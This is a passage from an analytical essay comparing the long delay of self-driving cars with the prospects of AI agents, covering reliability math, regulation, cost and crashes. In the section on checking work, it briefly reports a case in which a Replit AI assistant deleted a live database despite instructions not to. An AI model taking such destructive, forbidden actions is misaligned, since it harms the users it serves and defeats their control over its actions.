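The strong claim covers "most uses of AI", a much broader group than the uses Karpathy described, where failures do serious harm. It includes a chatbot that suggests recipes, a program that drafts letters for someone to sign, and an agent that moves money without asking. Only the agent has much in common with a robotaxi, because both act without anyone checking their work and their mistakes are hard to reverse. Forecasters would do better to ask whether a product has these two features than whether it uses AI.

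Even Karpathy based his estimate of a decade for agents only partly on the march of nines. He meant agents that a company could employ like interns, and he listed abilities that current agents lacked, such as remembering what people had told them and operating a computer well. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult, and after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, he said that "it just feels like a decade to me". He was also reacting to much bolder forecasts. Fortune (2025) contrasted his view with those of two company heads. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had called 2025 the year of AI agents, and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

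The day after Karpathy's interview came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed that agents able to replace an employee would not arrive that year, but said that very good coding agents already had. Karpathy changed his view within weeks. Between November and December 2025, he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand to having agents write about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In February, The Decoder reported him saying that agents had barely worked before December and had since become reliable. He said one had built him a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He made these comments before he joined Anthropic, which sells such agents. Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) covered the move that June.

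His reversal is strong evidence against a ten-year wait for useful coding agents. Some of the agents he praised had not existed a year before the interview. The reversal is weaker evidence about production software, because in January he was still telling programmers to watch the agents "like a hawk" on any code that mattered. He said they built on wrong assumptions without checking them and made subtle conceptual errors, as a hasty junior developer might. A programmer who reads everything an agent writes is supervising it much as a driver supervises Tesla's software, so widespread use with that supervision does not show that anyone could safely stop reading.

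The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that it rose from about five hours to about 12 between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, though with a very wide margin of error. Those figures are for a success rate of 50%, less than a third of a nine. They show how quickly the work that agents can attempt is growing, but not how rarely agents fail, which was Vance's question.

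In late 2026, Patel likewise saw both fast progress and a continuing gap. Early that year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away or further. By November he expected it by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they are at work. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude from what a model can do that it can already take over office jobs.

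### What one case can support

The length of the delay in self-driving depends on which events mark its start and end. Carnegie Mellon's van steered itself in 1986, 34 years before Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public, while Karpathy's ride came only six or seven years before the opening. Karpathy objects to saying that self-driving took a decade. He will consider it finished when it is so common that people no longer need a driver's license, and by that definition the delay is still growing.

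One example is weak evidence about AI in general. Suppose we knew nothing about what share of AI uses take a decade to become dependable, and treated every share from zero to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one use that took a decade, our best estimate of the share would be two thirds, but we could be 95% confident only that it was above 22%. That is too low to establish that most uses take a decade.

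Self-driving is weak evidence of a general gap between demonstration and product, because it is not a random example. People discuss it because it came so late, and they rarely write about delay when an AI product works within a year of its first demonstration. Counting Waymo, Tesla and Cruise as three cases would add little evidence, since all three faced the same task on the same kinds of roads.

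The weak claim needs much less support, because one clear case is enough to show that an excellent demonstration can come many years before a product. The reasoning about rare failures explains why this could happen again wherever nobody checks the system's work. A forecaster who wanted to predict a date for another product would have to know the system's current failure rate, how quickly it is falling, and what rate users could accept.

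### From missing driverless cars to distant general AI

Some skeptics see the lack of a fully self-driving car as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, is a long way off. Most adults can learn to drive, so an AGI should be able to drive anywhere they can, which is level 5. Driving also seems far narrower than general intelligence, so developers should have mastered it first. Yet nobody has built a level 5 car, despite billions of dollars and, at Tesla, an enormous fleet of customers' cars to learn from. The skeptics infer that current methods cope badly with unfamiliar situations, which an AGI would have to handle.

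This is a reasonable judgment of present systems, since a system that could not learn to drive would lack an ability that most people have. However, a model might interpret traffic correctly and still be too large or too slow to run on a car's computer.

The inference about the future is much weaker, because it assumes that AI masters tasks in roughly the order of their difficulty for people. Karpathy describes the intelligence of language models as "jagged". They can outperform people at some kinds of problem solving and still rank 9.11 above 9.9. In November 2026, when nobody had a level 5 car, Patel judged that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. Companies also have little reason to build a level 5 car while they can earn money from taxis in selected cities, so its absence partly reflects what they chose to work on.

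A more careful version of the argument depends on how likely it is that nobody would have reached level 5 by 2023 if AGI were going to arrive by 2035. Those who find this quite likely point out that 12 years is a long time in AI. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success turned most of the field to neural networks, appeared in 2012, less than 12 years before the end of 2023.

How much the lack of a level 5 car in 2023 matters depends on whether driving has to come before AGI. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and thinks the lack of such a car was 95% likely if AGI is not coming by then. If they think the lack was 80% likely even with AGI on the way, their estimate should fall only to about 27%. If they think the lack was just 30% likely in that case, their estimate should fall to 12%. People who disagree about the argument mostly disagree about whether driving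 has to come first, and the lack of a car does not settle that question.

The same reasoning weakens the opposite argument, that AGI must be near because Waymo's cars now drive themselves. Driverless taxis that operate only in mapped parts of chosen cities, with people on call to help, could well have arrived by 2026 whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

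## The view that driving is an unusual case

If self-driving cars were delayed mainly by problems specific to driving, other AI products won't necessarily be as late. Christiano took this view in July 2023, when he conceded his bets on robotaxis. He thought that people who expected reliability to hold back AI everywhere were generalizing too much from one example.

### Why a driver's job is unlike most jobs

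Most driving is easy, and the driver's main task is to stay alert and avoid a serious mistake in the rare moments when it is not. Christiano argues that few other jobs are like this. A software engineer can think before writing anything, test the result and revise it the next day, while a driver makes a long series of snap judgments with no chance to check them.

He adds that in many jobs the exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as dangers. A mathematician can do well by trying a hundred approaches and finding one that works, while a driver who fails to get safely through one intersection in a hundred is dangerously bad. A system that was brilliant once in a hundred attempts could therefore be useless in a car but valuable in mathematics, provided someone could pick out the brilliant attempt.

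Christiano's claim that most jobs are unlike driving is plausible, but he did not count how many resemble it. Air traffic controllers and anesthetists, for example, also spend long, easy stretches waiting for a rare emergency, and their mistakes can kill people.

He also conceded much to the other side. He sees a gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning, and thinks it is much wider than an outsider would guess from academic benchmarks. He had underestimated it for self-driving cars, and had made similar mistakes about other systems before he worked in the field. So he agrees with Karpathy that an impressive demonstration can come long before a dependable product. But he does not infer a ten-year rule from this, and recommends wide uncertainty about how long the gap takes to close.

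The lost bets also led him to trust skeptical priors slightly more, that is, to start from the assumption that new technology will take longer than it seems. The change was small because someone who gives an event even odds should not be very surprised when it doesn't happen. He said his other forecasts about AI over those seven years had missed about equally often in both directions. He still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts.

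Christiano said that people who worked on self-driving cars had told him his robotaxi forecast was too optimistic, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low. This is some evidence that the cases differ, but people who expect a technology to succeed soon are more likely to work on it.

### Moravec's paradox

Christiano argues that nobody knows whether driving is an easy problem for machines, and that it could be as hard for them as being a scientist, or harder. Many people who see the late arrival of driverless cars as bad news for AI assume that driving is easy and that machines should have solved it long before science or programming.

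His reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that making a computer play checkers like an adult was fairly easy, but giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and think of it as hard.

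Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil thinks people misjudge such tasks because they measure difficulty by the gap between the best performers and the typical one. Mathematics looks hard because some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, while seeing looks easy because nearly everyone does it about equally well. But people may be so similar at seeing only because evolution has worked on the skill for so long.

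Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, so driving looks easy in the same way, but a 16-year-old learner has already spent 16 years learning to see, judge speed and guess what other people will do. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second, which would give the learner 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^24 calculations' worth of training before the first lesson. Drivers differ so little partly because of evolution, but also because engineers design roads for people of average skill.

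In December 2024 Erdil used the paradox to forecast that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before jobs that demand fine perception and movement, such as plumbing and surgery. By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, while no car could drive itself everywhere, so events have followed that order so far. The forecast fits less well if a self-driving taxi service in one mapped area counts as driving, because Waymo opened one to the public in 2020, five years before coding agents were good enough for Karpathy to hand them most of his work.

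In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He points out that AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the pattern would appear even if there were no underlying law. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on evolutionarily older skills rather than being a separate ability.

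Narayanan's point about selection is good, but it weakens Erdil's forecast more than Christiano's argument. Christiano's argument requires only that how easy a task is for humans is a poor guide to how soon machines will do it. If Narayanan is right that no rule connects the two, there is no reason to think driving should have come before science. His essay is less convincing where it treats superhuman reasoning by AI as a myth. That view is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026, at least for fields where someone can check the answer.

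### What slows down a car but not a program

Several features of driving would delay self-driving cars even if their software were very capable. Patel cited some of them in his October 2025 interview with Karpathy as reasons to expect other kinds of AI to spread faster.

The most familiar argument for this view is that a crash cannot be undone, so carmakers have to find dangerous faults before anyone gets hurt. A software company can release an unfinished product and fix what its users report. Karpathy gives how much harm a failure can do as a reason for the delay in self-driving, but he thinks the same is true of serious software, where the possible harm is "almost unbounded". He is right that nobody can recall leaked personal data. But engineers can first run new code on a separate copy of the system, where a mistake does no damage. The nearest equivalent for a car is a simulator, which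 reproduces a street much less faithfully than a copied program reproduces the original.

Sidewalk delivery robots give a rough idea of how much the severity of failures affects deployment. They are small and travel at walking pace, so a collision seldom does serious harm. By its own count, Starship's robots had made 100,000 deliveries by August 2019 and 2 million by October 2021. In August 2019, Waymo's customers still generally rode with an employee in the car. The lower risk of serious harm probably helped the robots spread early, though sidewalks are also simpler than roads.

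A driver also has to make decisions quickly. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 95 feet every second, so if its software took five seconds to work out a difficult scene, the car would travel nearly 480 feet in the meantime. A coding agent can spend an hour on a difficult step with no consequence except the delay and the computing bill.

The need for speed also limits the size of the software. Sending every decision to a distant data center would add delay and would fail without a phone signal, so the main computer has to fit in the car and run off its battery. Tesla has worked to a power limit of about 100 watts for this computer. Over ten hours of driving, a 100-watt computer uses 1 kilowatt-hour, or just under 2% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that needed ten times as much power would use 18%.

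Patel guessed that driving models had only tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while one of the language models he discussed with Karpathy has 70 billion. Karpathy thought this objection was roughly right, but added that AI doing office work on a huge scale would also need to respond quickly, because its providers would have limited computing power. That limit is much looser than the one on driving, where a slow response can kill someone rather than just cost money.

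Each additional copy of a driving system also needs a vehicle. Even at the Cybercab's price of $29,990, another 100,000 vehicles would cost about $3 billion, excluding cleaning and charging. A company can start another copy of a coding agent in moments, on computers it already rents. Karpathy fully accepted this point, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But the price of cars explains only why robotaxis spread slowly after the first services opened, not why the first service took so long.

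Finally, much of the harm from bad driving falls on people who never accepted the risk. Someone who uses an unreliable chatbot can decide that the occasional error is worth it. A robotaxi company might find plenty of passengers willing to accept a higher risk, but it cannot sell them a cheap and unreliable version, because their consent would not cover the cyclist in the next lane.

Software can hurt outsiders as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, which could have harmed their employees or tenants. Each of these features also occurs outside driving, but driving is unusual because it combines all of them. A program that drafts letters for someone to sign has hardly any.

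### Whether common sense now comes with the model

In his most important objection, Patel suggested that the self-driving companies had spent much of their time making perception robust and giving the car enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving it down the road. Models trained on vast amounts of text and images now bring these abilities to any task. If so, introducing AI to a new kind of work would be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

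Waymo's rapid expansion after its third city fits this comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about AI generally in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, arguing that people often attempt something too early, but that once the groundwork exists, new abilities tend to follow quickly and without much extra work.

Karpathy was not sure he agreed with Patel. He said language models still made many mistakes and had many gaps, and that nobody knew how much they provided "for free". But he also said a special-purpose system may be harder to build, because it does not emerge from something more general that a company is already training. This helps Patel's case, since it means self-driving companies had to do work that later AI developers could skip.

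Karpathy's experience soon moved him closer to Patel's view. In February 2026, he attributed the sudden usefulness of coding agents to the models' higher quality, coherence and tenacity (quoted in Willison, 2026). Those are general improvements, whereas he remembered progress at Tesla as fixing one failure after another.

In September 2026, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler tested the idea on driving itself, in a small experiment reported in *DrivingBench*. They let general-purpose AI models control the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from its earlier mistakes. A person in the car kept a foot over the brake.

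The course was easy. The lane was 8 meters wide, more than twice the width of an ordinary one, and the researchers capped the speed at 3.5 meters per second, or about 8 miles per hour, according to *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. However, the car kept following the last command while a model worked out the next one.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the four models to finish the course. It got 49% of the way on its first attempt and covered the full 134.7 meters on its second, in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. It averaged about 1 mile per hour on a route a person could have walked in under two minutes. The computing cost $7.74, or roughly $92 a mile. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got no further than 45% in three attempts. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose* that most attempts ended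 before the first corner, usually because the model misidentified which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

That was a failure of perception, and Patel had said perception now came with the model, so the experiment supports Karpathy's doubts. But Astra completed the course without special training as a driver. The experiment included too few attempts, all in one parking lot, to show how much a general model contributes. It does suggest that a model can reason well about text and still misread a simple street scene, as Moravec would have expected.

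### When checking rescues an unreliable system

The largest difference between programming and driving may be that a program can fail without affecting the public. Suppose a coding agent fails on one task in ten (one nine of reliability per task), while a car crashes once in 10,000 miles (four nines per mile). The car would still crash about 26 times as often as a human driver, and a fleet of such cars driving Waymo's 200 million miles a year would have 20,000 crashes a year.

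The agent can test its work and try again. If it fails with probability p each time, its errors are independent, and the test catches every failure, the chance that it fails k times in a row is p^k. With p = 0.1, three attempts reduce the failure rate to one task in a thousand. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs only 1.11 attempts per task on average, so retrying adds little work beyond running the tests.

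This depends heavily on both assumptions, as the table shows. Each row uses the same agent, which fails 10% of tasks on the first attempt. A task counts as a failure if the agent delivers wrong work or runs out of attempts.

| Situation | 1 attempt | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, perfect test | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Independent errors, test misses one wrong answer in ten | 10% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
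| Half the failures are on tasks the agent can never do, perfect test | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Test contains the same misunderstanding as the work | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the test misses a share m of wrong answers, extra attempts stop helping at a failure rate of:

pm / (1 − p + pm)

With m = 0.1 this is 1.1%, and with m = 0.01 it is 0.11%. After the first few attempts, improving the test helps far more than trying again. The case in the last row can easily happen when an agent misreads its instructions and then writes its own tests, since work based on the misreading will pass those tests. The case in the third row is less worrying than it looks, because a perfect test at least shows which tasks the agent cannot do, so the agent can hand those to a person.

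Rabanser and colleagues offer some evidence on whether real errors are independent. They gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one in web research and one in customer service, and ran each task five times. To measure consistency, they scored each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the scores. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 1, although its average success rate is also 90%.

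All 15 models had low consistency, often failing at tasks they had shown they could do. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as a defect, which it is for an agent that gets only one attempt. But inconsistency is an advantage when there is a good test, because a retry can fix an intermittent failure.

The agents could not reliably provide that test themselves. On the web research tasks, newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, although they had generally improved at this on customer service tasks. They need an outside check, and many fields lack a quick one. Narayanan suggests that this is what limits AI in law, since no program can write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which are good.

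A car can correct some of its own mistakes, since the next camera image can show that it misread the last one. But if its software misinterprets a row of cones, the car will probably repeat the mistake, and so will every other car running the same software. Three Waymos drove into the same freeway work zone on November 9, 2026, as one would expect if errors are not independent.

Work also has to be checked before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a second attempt could not have prevented that. In their customer service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Recent models broke the rules much less often, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended still learns of a mistake only after paying the refund.

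## Whether ability, or law, cost and trust, caused the delay

Most of the evidence suggests that cars could not yet drive well enough on their own in the years that forecasters of the 2010s named, so the forecasters seem to have misjudged AI and not just its deployment. Companies kept safety drivers even where the law let them take the driver out, and their test records suggest that the software still needed one. Law, cost and trust explain more of the delay after 2020, when Waymo could run cars with nobody at the wheel but expanded slowly.

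### The case that the cars were ready

*Self-Driving Cars are (a) magical, (b) ready, and (c) should be allowed* (Walk, 2024) argues that the main obstacle was never the technology. Walk, an early investor in Cruise, had been saying for years that people first had to agree on what counts as "safe enough". He cites Waymo's insurance claims as evidence that the cars are now safer than human drivers. But those insurance claims come from driverless miles in the 2020s, so they can't show that the cars were ready in 2017, when he first made the argument.

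People seem to judge machines more harshly than human drivers. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* contrasts the attention paid to Waymo's stalled cars during the San Francisco power cut with the more than 100 deaths a day from human driving in the United States. Semafor attributes Google's slow rollout to the risk of losing public trust. It also cites a 2017 RAND report which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

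The financial risk of a fatal crash could give a company good reason to keep a safety driver even after its car is as safe as a human driver. A rough calculation might assume that the safety driver costs $2 a mile and prevents every death the software would cause, and that one such death would destroy a program worth $10 billion. The company should then keep the driver until the software would cause less than one death per 5 billion miles, which is more than 50 times safer than people. If only one death in ten ended the program, the threshold would still be 500 million miles, or about five times safer than people. The calculation leaves out what the company would gain by being first, which is a reason to remove the driver sooner.

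### Narayanan and Kapoor's account

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is often read as saying that deployment, not ability, sets the pace of AI. They distinguish inventing a method from building products, and both from the slower process by which people and organizations adopt those products.

They compare self-driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses the same example to argue that adoption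 limits the speed of innovation.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different claim from Walk's. They think the cars' abilities improved slowly because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. They say regulation played only a "small but helpful role". In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that self-improving AI would become capable enough to make calculations about such limits irrelevant.

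The loop explains part of the delay, but companies could collect road data without removing the driver. Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* pointed out that Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles and still fell short. Tesla gathered data from a far larger fleet of customers' cars, yet took more than five years longer than Waymo to carry passengers with no employee on board. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla used fewer kinds of sensor, but more miles on public roads were evidently not enough.

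### Whether services came sooner where the rules were light

American states offer a rough natural experiment because each sets its own rules on whether a car may drive itself. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed cars with nobody on board statewide and barred cities from adding their own rules. Arizona explicitly allowed them in March 2018. California required separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer a service, and companies also needed permission from its Public Utilities Commission to charge fares.

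| State | When driverless cars became legal | First driverless taxis for the public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020, Waymo | 2.5 years |
| California | April 2018, with a permit | February 2022, Cruise | 4 years |
| Texas | September 2017 | Late 2022, Cruise | 5 years |
| Florida | July 2019 | Early 2026, Waymo | 6.5 years |
| New York | Still illegal without a safety driver | None | |

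Driverless service began in Arizona, then reached California before Texas and Florida, despite California's stricter rules. *Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear* (Vanian, 2022) describes the Californian service, which Cruise opened in San Francisco after trying it on employees. If law had been the main obstacle, companies should have rushed to Austin and Miami in 2019. They may have feared losing their California permits after a crash in Texas, but this would not explain why they also waited in Arizona.

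Regulation made more difference once the software worked. In November 2026 all eight cities where Tesla ran taxis without safety drivers were in Texas and Florida, where lighter rules let it expand faster, according to Kothari. Waymo started testing in New York in 2025 with a specialist at the wheel, as the state requires. Massachusetts had no law allowing driverless taxis that year, and Boston's city council was debating whether to require a person in every car. Neither city had a driverless service by late 2026. Snow and dense traffic might have kept Waymo out of both for a while even if the law had allowed driverless service, but nobody can test this until it does.

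Federal rules restrict how a self-driving car is built more than how it drives. They were written for cars with a human driver, so a maker that wants to leave out the brake pedal has needed an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. GM applied in 2018 for the car it had promised for 2019, and again in 2022 for a shuttle called the Origin. It received neither exemption, and in 2024 it shelved the Origin, citing regulatory uncertainty. This is the clearest case of law stopping a vehicle, but the law did not stop the service, because GM's subsidiary Cruise was carrying passengers in ordinary Chevrolet Bolts with a steering wheel and pedals.

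Regulators began to loosen these rules in 2026. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported the June proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency also wants to remove or amend other requirements, such as the one for mirrors. By then Tesla was testing the Cybercab on public roads in Austin, according to *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026).

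NHTSA is also planning the country's first federal test of how well self-driving software drives. The Office of Management and Budget lists it as a rule that would start with public comment and lead to repeatable tests of particular driving skills. Morrison hopes to finish it before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Some critics think the government regulated too little. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* says policymakers had no effective system to assure the public that the cars were safe, and a Scientific American article similarly argued that strict federal rules would help the industry earn trust. They may be right about trust in general, but the lack of official approval can't have deterred many passengers, since Waymo reached half a million rides a week without any federal driving test.

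### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its developers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.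 The board named her inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety practices.

Uber's software was far from ready. That month the New York Times, citing internal documents, reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, although the company hoped to open a driverless service by the end of the year.

The death did hurt public trust. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% a few months after the death. But the practical damage was mainly to Uber. Arizona barred the company from testing, and it did not run its cars in self-driving mode on any public road for nine months. Arizona let Waymo continue in the neighboring suburbs. California gave Waymo its first permit to test without a driver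 that October, and Waymo began selling rides in December.

### The collision that ended Cruise

Cruise's case involved all the suspected causes of the delay at once, namely ability, law, cost and trust. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

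Cruise employees met regulators the next day and showed, or tried to show, a video of the whole event. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video in some meetings, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA.

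The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. A year later the company admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. It also agreed to recall about 1,200 cars for braking too hard, according to Fortune (2024). GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

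Cruise had shown signs of weak software long before the collision. In 2018, the year before GM's planned launch, The Information reported from internal data that the cars often swerved, hesitated and stopped for bushes at the side of the road. Hiltzik reports in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that Brooks took almost 40 rides in 2023, and that on one the car froze in an intersection in front of oncoming traffic. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) describes San Francisco police and firefighters waving and shouting at a driverless car, which did not respond, and then disabling it. California had let Cruise onto the streets despite such problems, so in 2023 its rules arguably allowed more than the cars could handle.

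In July 2026, emergency crews were still complaining about robotaxis, and NHTSA told the companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that the agency called a car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public".

Narayanan and Kapoor see a pattern in which Waymo was careful and came to lead the market, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and failed. They believe the companies' safety records helped cause these results, and point out that losing its license was a major reason Cruise fell behind. This explanation is convincing for Cruise, but the comparison covers only four companies, and Waymo also had an early start and a rich owner. The fourth company, Tesla, had a growing taxi service by late 2026 despite what they called an aggressive approach.

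### What the companies could afford

Four large American efforts ended between 2020 and 2024, and money figured in every case.

| Company | End | What the owner said | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Sold to Aurora, December 2020 | The team could deliver the technology faster at Aurora | Uber invested $400 million in the buyer |
| Lyft's Level 5 | Sold to Toyota, April 2021 | The sale would bring Lyft to profit sooner | Saved $100 million a year |
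| Argo AI | Closed, October 2022 | Profitable self-driving at scale was a long way off | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion |
| Cruise | Closed, December 2024 | Growth would take too much time and money in a crowded market | Over $10 billion spent |

These statements don't separate cost from ability. Ford probably wouldn't have given up on Argo if it had expected a profitable service within a year. The bank Morgan Stanley made the same connection in September 2019, when it cut its valuation of Waymo by 40%, to $105 billion, because of delays in the technology.

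The high price of self-driving cars was a smaller problem than it seems. Waymo's chief executive said in 2021 that one of its equipped cars cost no more than a well-equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests about $150,000. Waymo's cars now average about 50,000 miles a year, so over five years a car at that price would cost 60 cents a mile. A $30,000 taxi driven as far would cost 12 cents a mile. The 48-cent difference is much less than a human driver's wages, which come to $1.33 a mile at $20 an hour and 15 miles per hour.

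Support staff can use up the saving on drivers. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car. A conventional taxi on the road 16 hours a day needs the equivalent of 2.8 full-time drivers, so Cruise had eliminated only about half of the labor. Better software needs fewer support workers, so their cost partly reflects the software's ability.

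The largest expense is engineering and expansion, which a company has to fund even if it gives few rides. Alphabet's smaller businesses, of which Waymo is the biggest, lost $4.4 billion in 2024. If Waymo accounted for half of that, it lost about $550 on each of its roughly 4 million rides. Only a much larger service can reduce the loss per ride. Losses were still rising steeply in October 2026, according to Fraga.

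Cost is therefore a good explanation for why robotaxis spread slowly and why only very rich companies persisted, but not for the missed dates. Safety drivers are expensive, so a company short of money has every reason to remove them as soon as its cars can drive without them.

The pandemic added months to the delay. Companies suspended passenger rides in March 2020, and Ford moved its planned launch from 2021 to 2022. But most of the famous promises were due in 2020 or earlier, and Waymo opened its driverless service during the pandemic.

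### Signs that the software was not ready

California's disengagement reports give the longest record of how self-driving cars performed in the years for which they had been promised. The table shows the average distance between disengagements, rounded from the companies' reports. Each reporting year ran from December to November.

| Reporting year | Waymo, miles | Cruise, miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,100 | 54 |
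| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,250 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 41,700 |

Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles for 2016, or one every three miles. Musk promised that same year a drive across the country with nobody touching the controls.

Each company decided which events to count, and they tested in different places. Waymo's figure fell by almost three quarters in 2021, when it was driving much more in San Francisco, though its software had surely not become that much worse. Cruise's figure that year was five times as good as Waymo's, yet Cruise lost its permits two years later. The figures can distinguish a car that needs help every few miles from one that needs it every few thousand, but are useful for little else.

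A better clue comes from simulating what would have happened if the safety driver had done nothing. Google did this for its California tests from September 2014 to November 2015, and found that its cars would have hit something 13 times in 424,000 miles, though in a couple of cases only a traffic cone. That is about one contact every 33,000 miles, compared with about one crash every 262,000 miles for human drivers. Waymo did the same for its driving in the Phoenix suburbs in 2019 and most of 2020, and counted 47 real and simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one every 130,000 miles. Many of these were bumps too slight for a person to report, and other road users were at fault in nearly all of them. The software probably became as safe as a human driver on quiet suburban streets between the two studies.

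The companies' choices are consistent with this. Arizona did not require safety drivers, yet Waymo kept them in most of its Phoenix taxis until October 2020. Texas did not require them in 2025 either, but Tesla put an employee in every car when it opened in Austin. Tesla apparently needed more than a year to remove the last of these employees, and Bonk called the progress slow. The employees sometimes had to take over, so they were not there only to reassure people, though fear of a scandal could explain some of the caution.

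### Which cause fits which years

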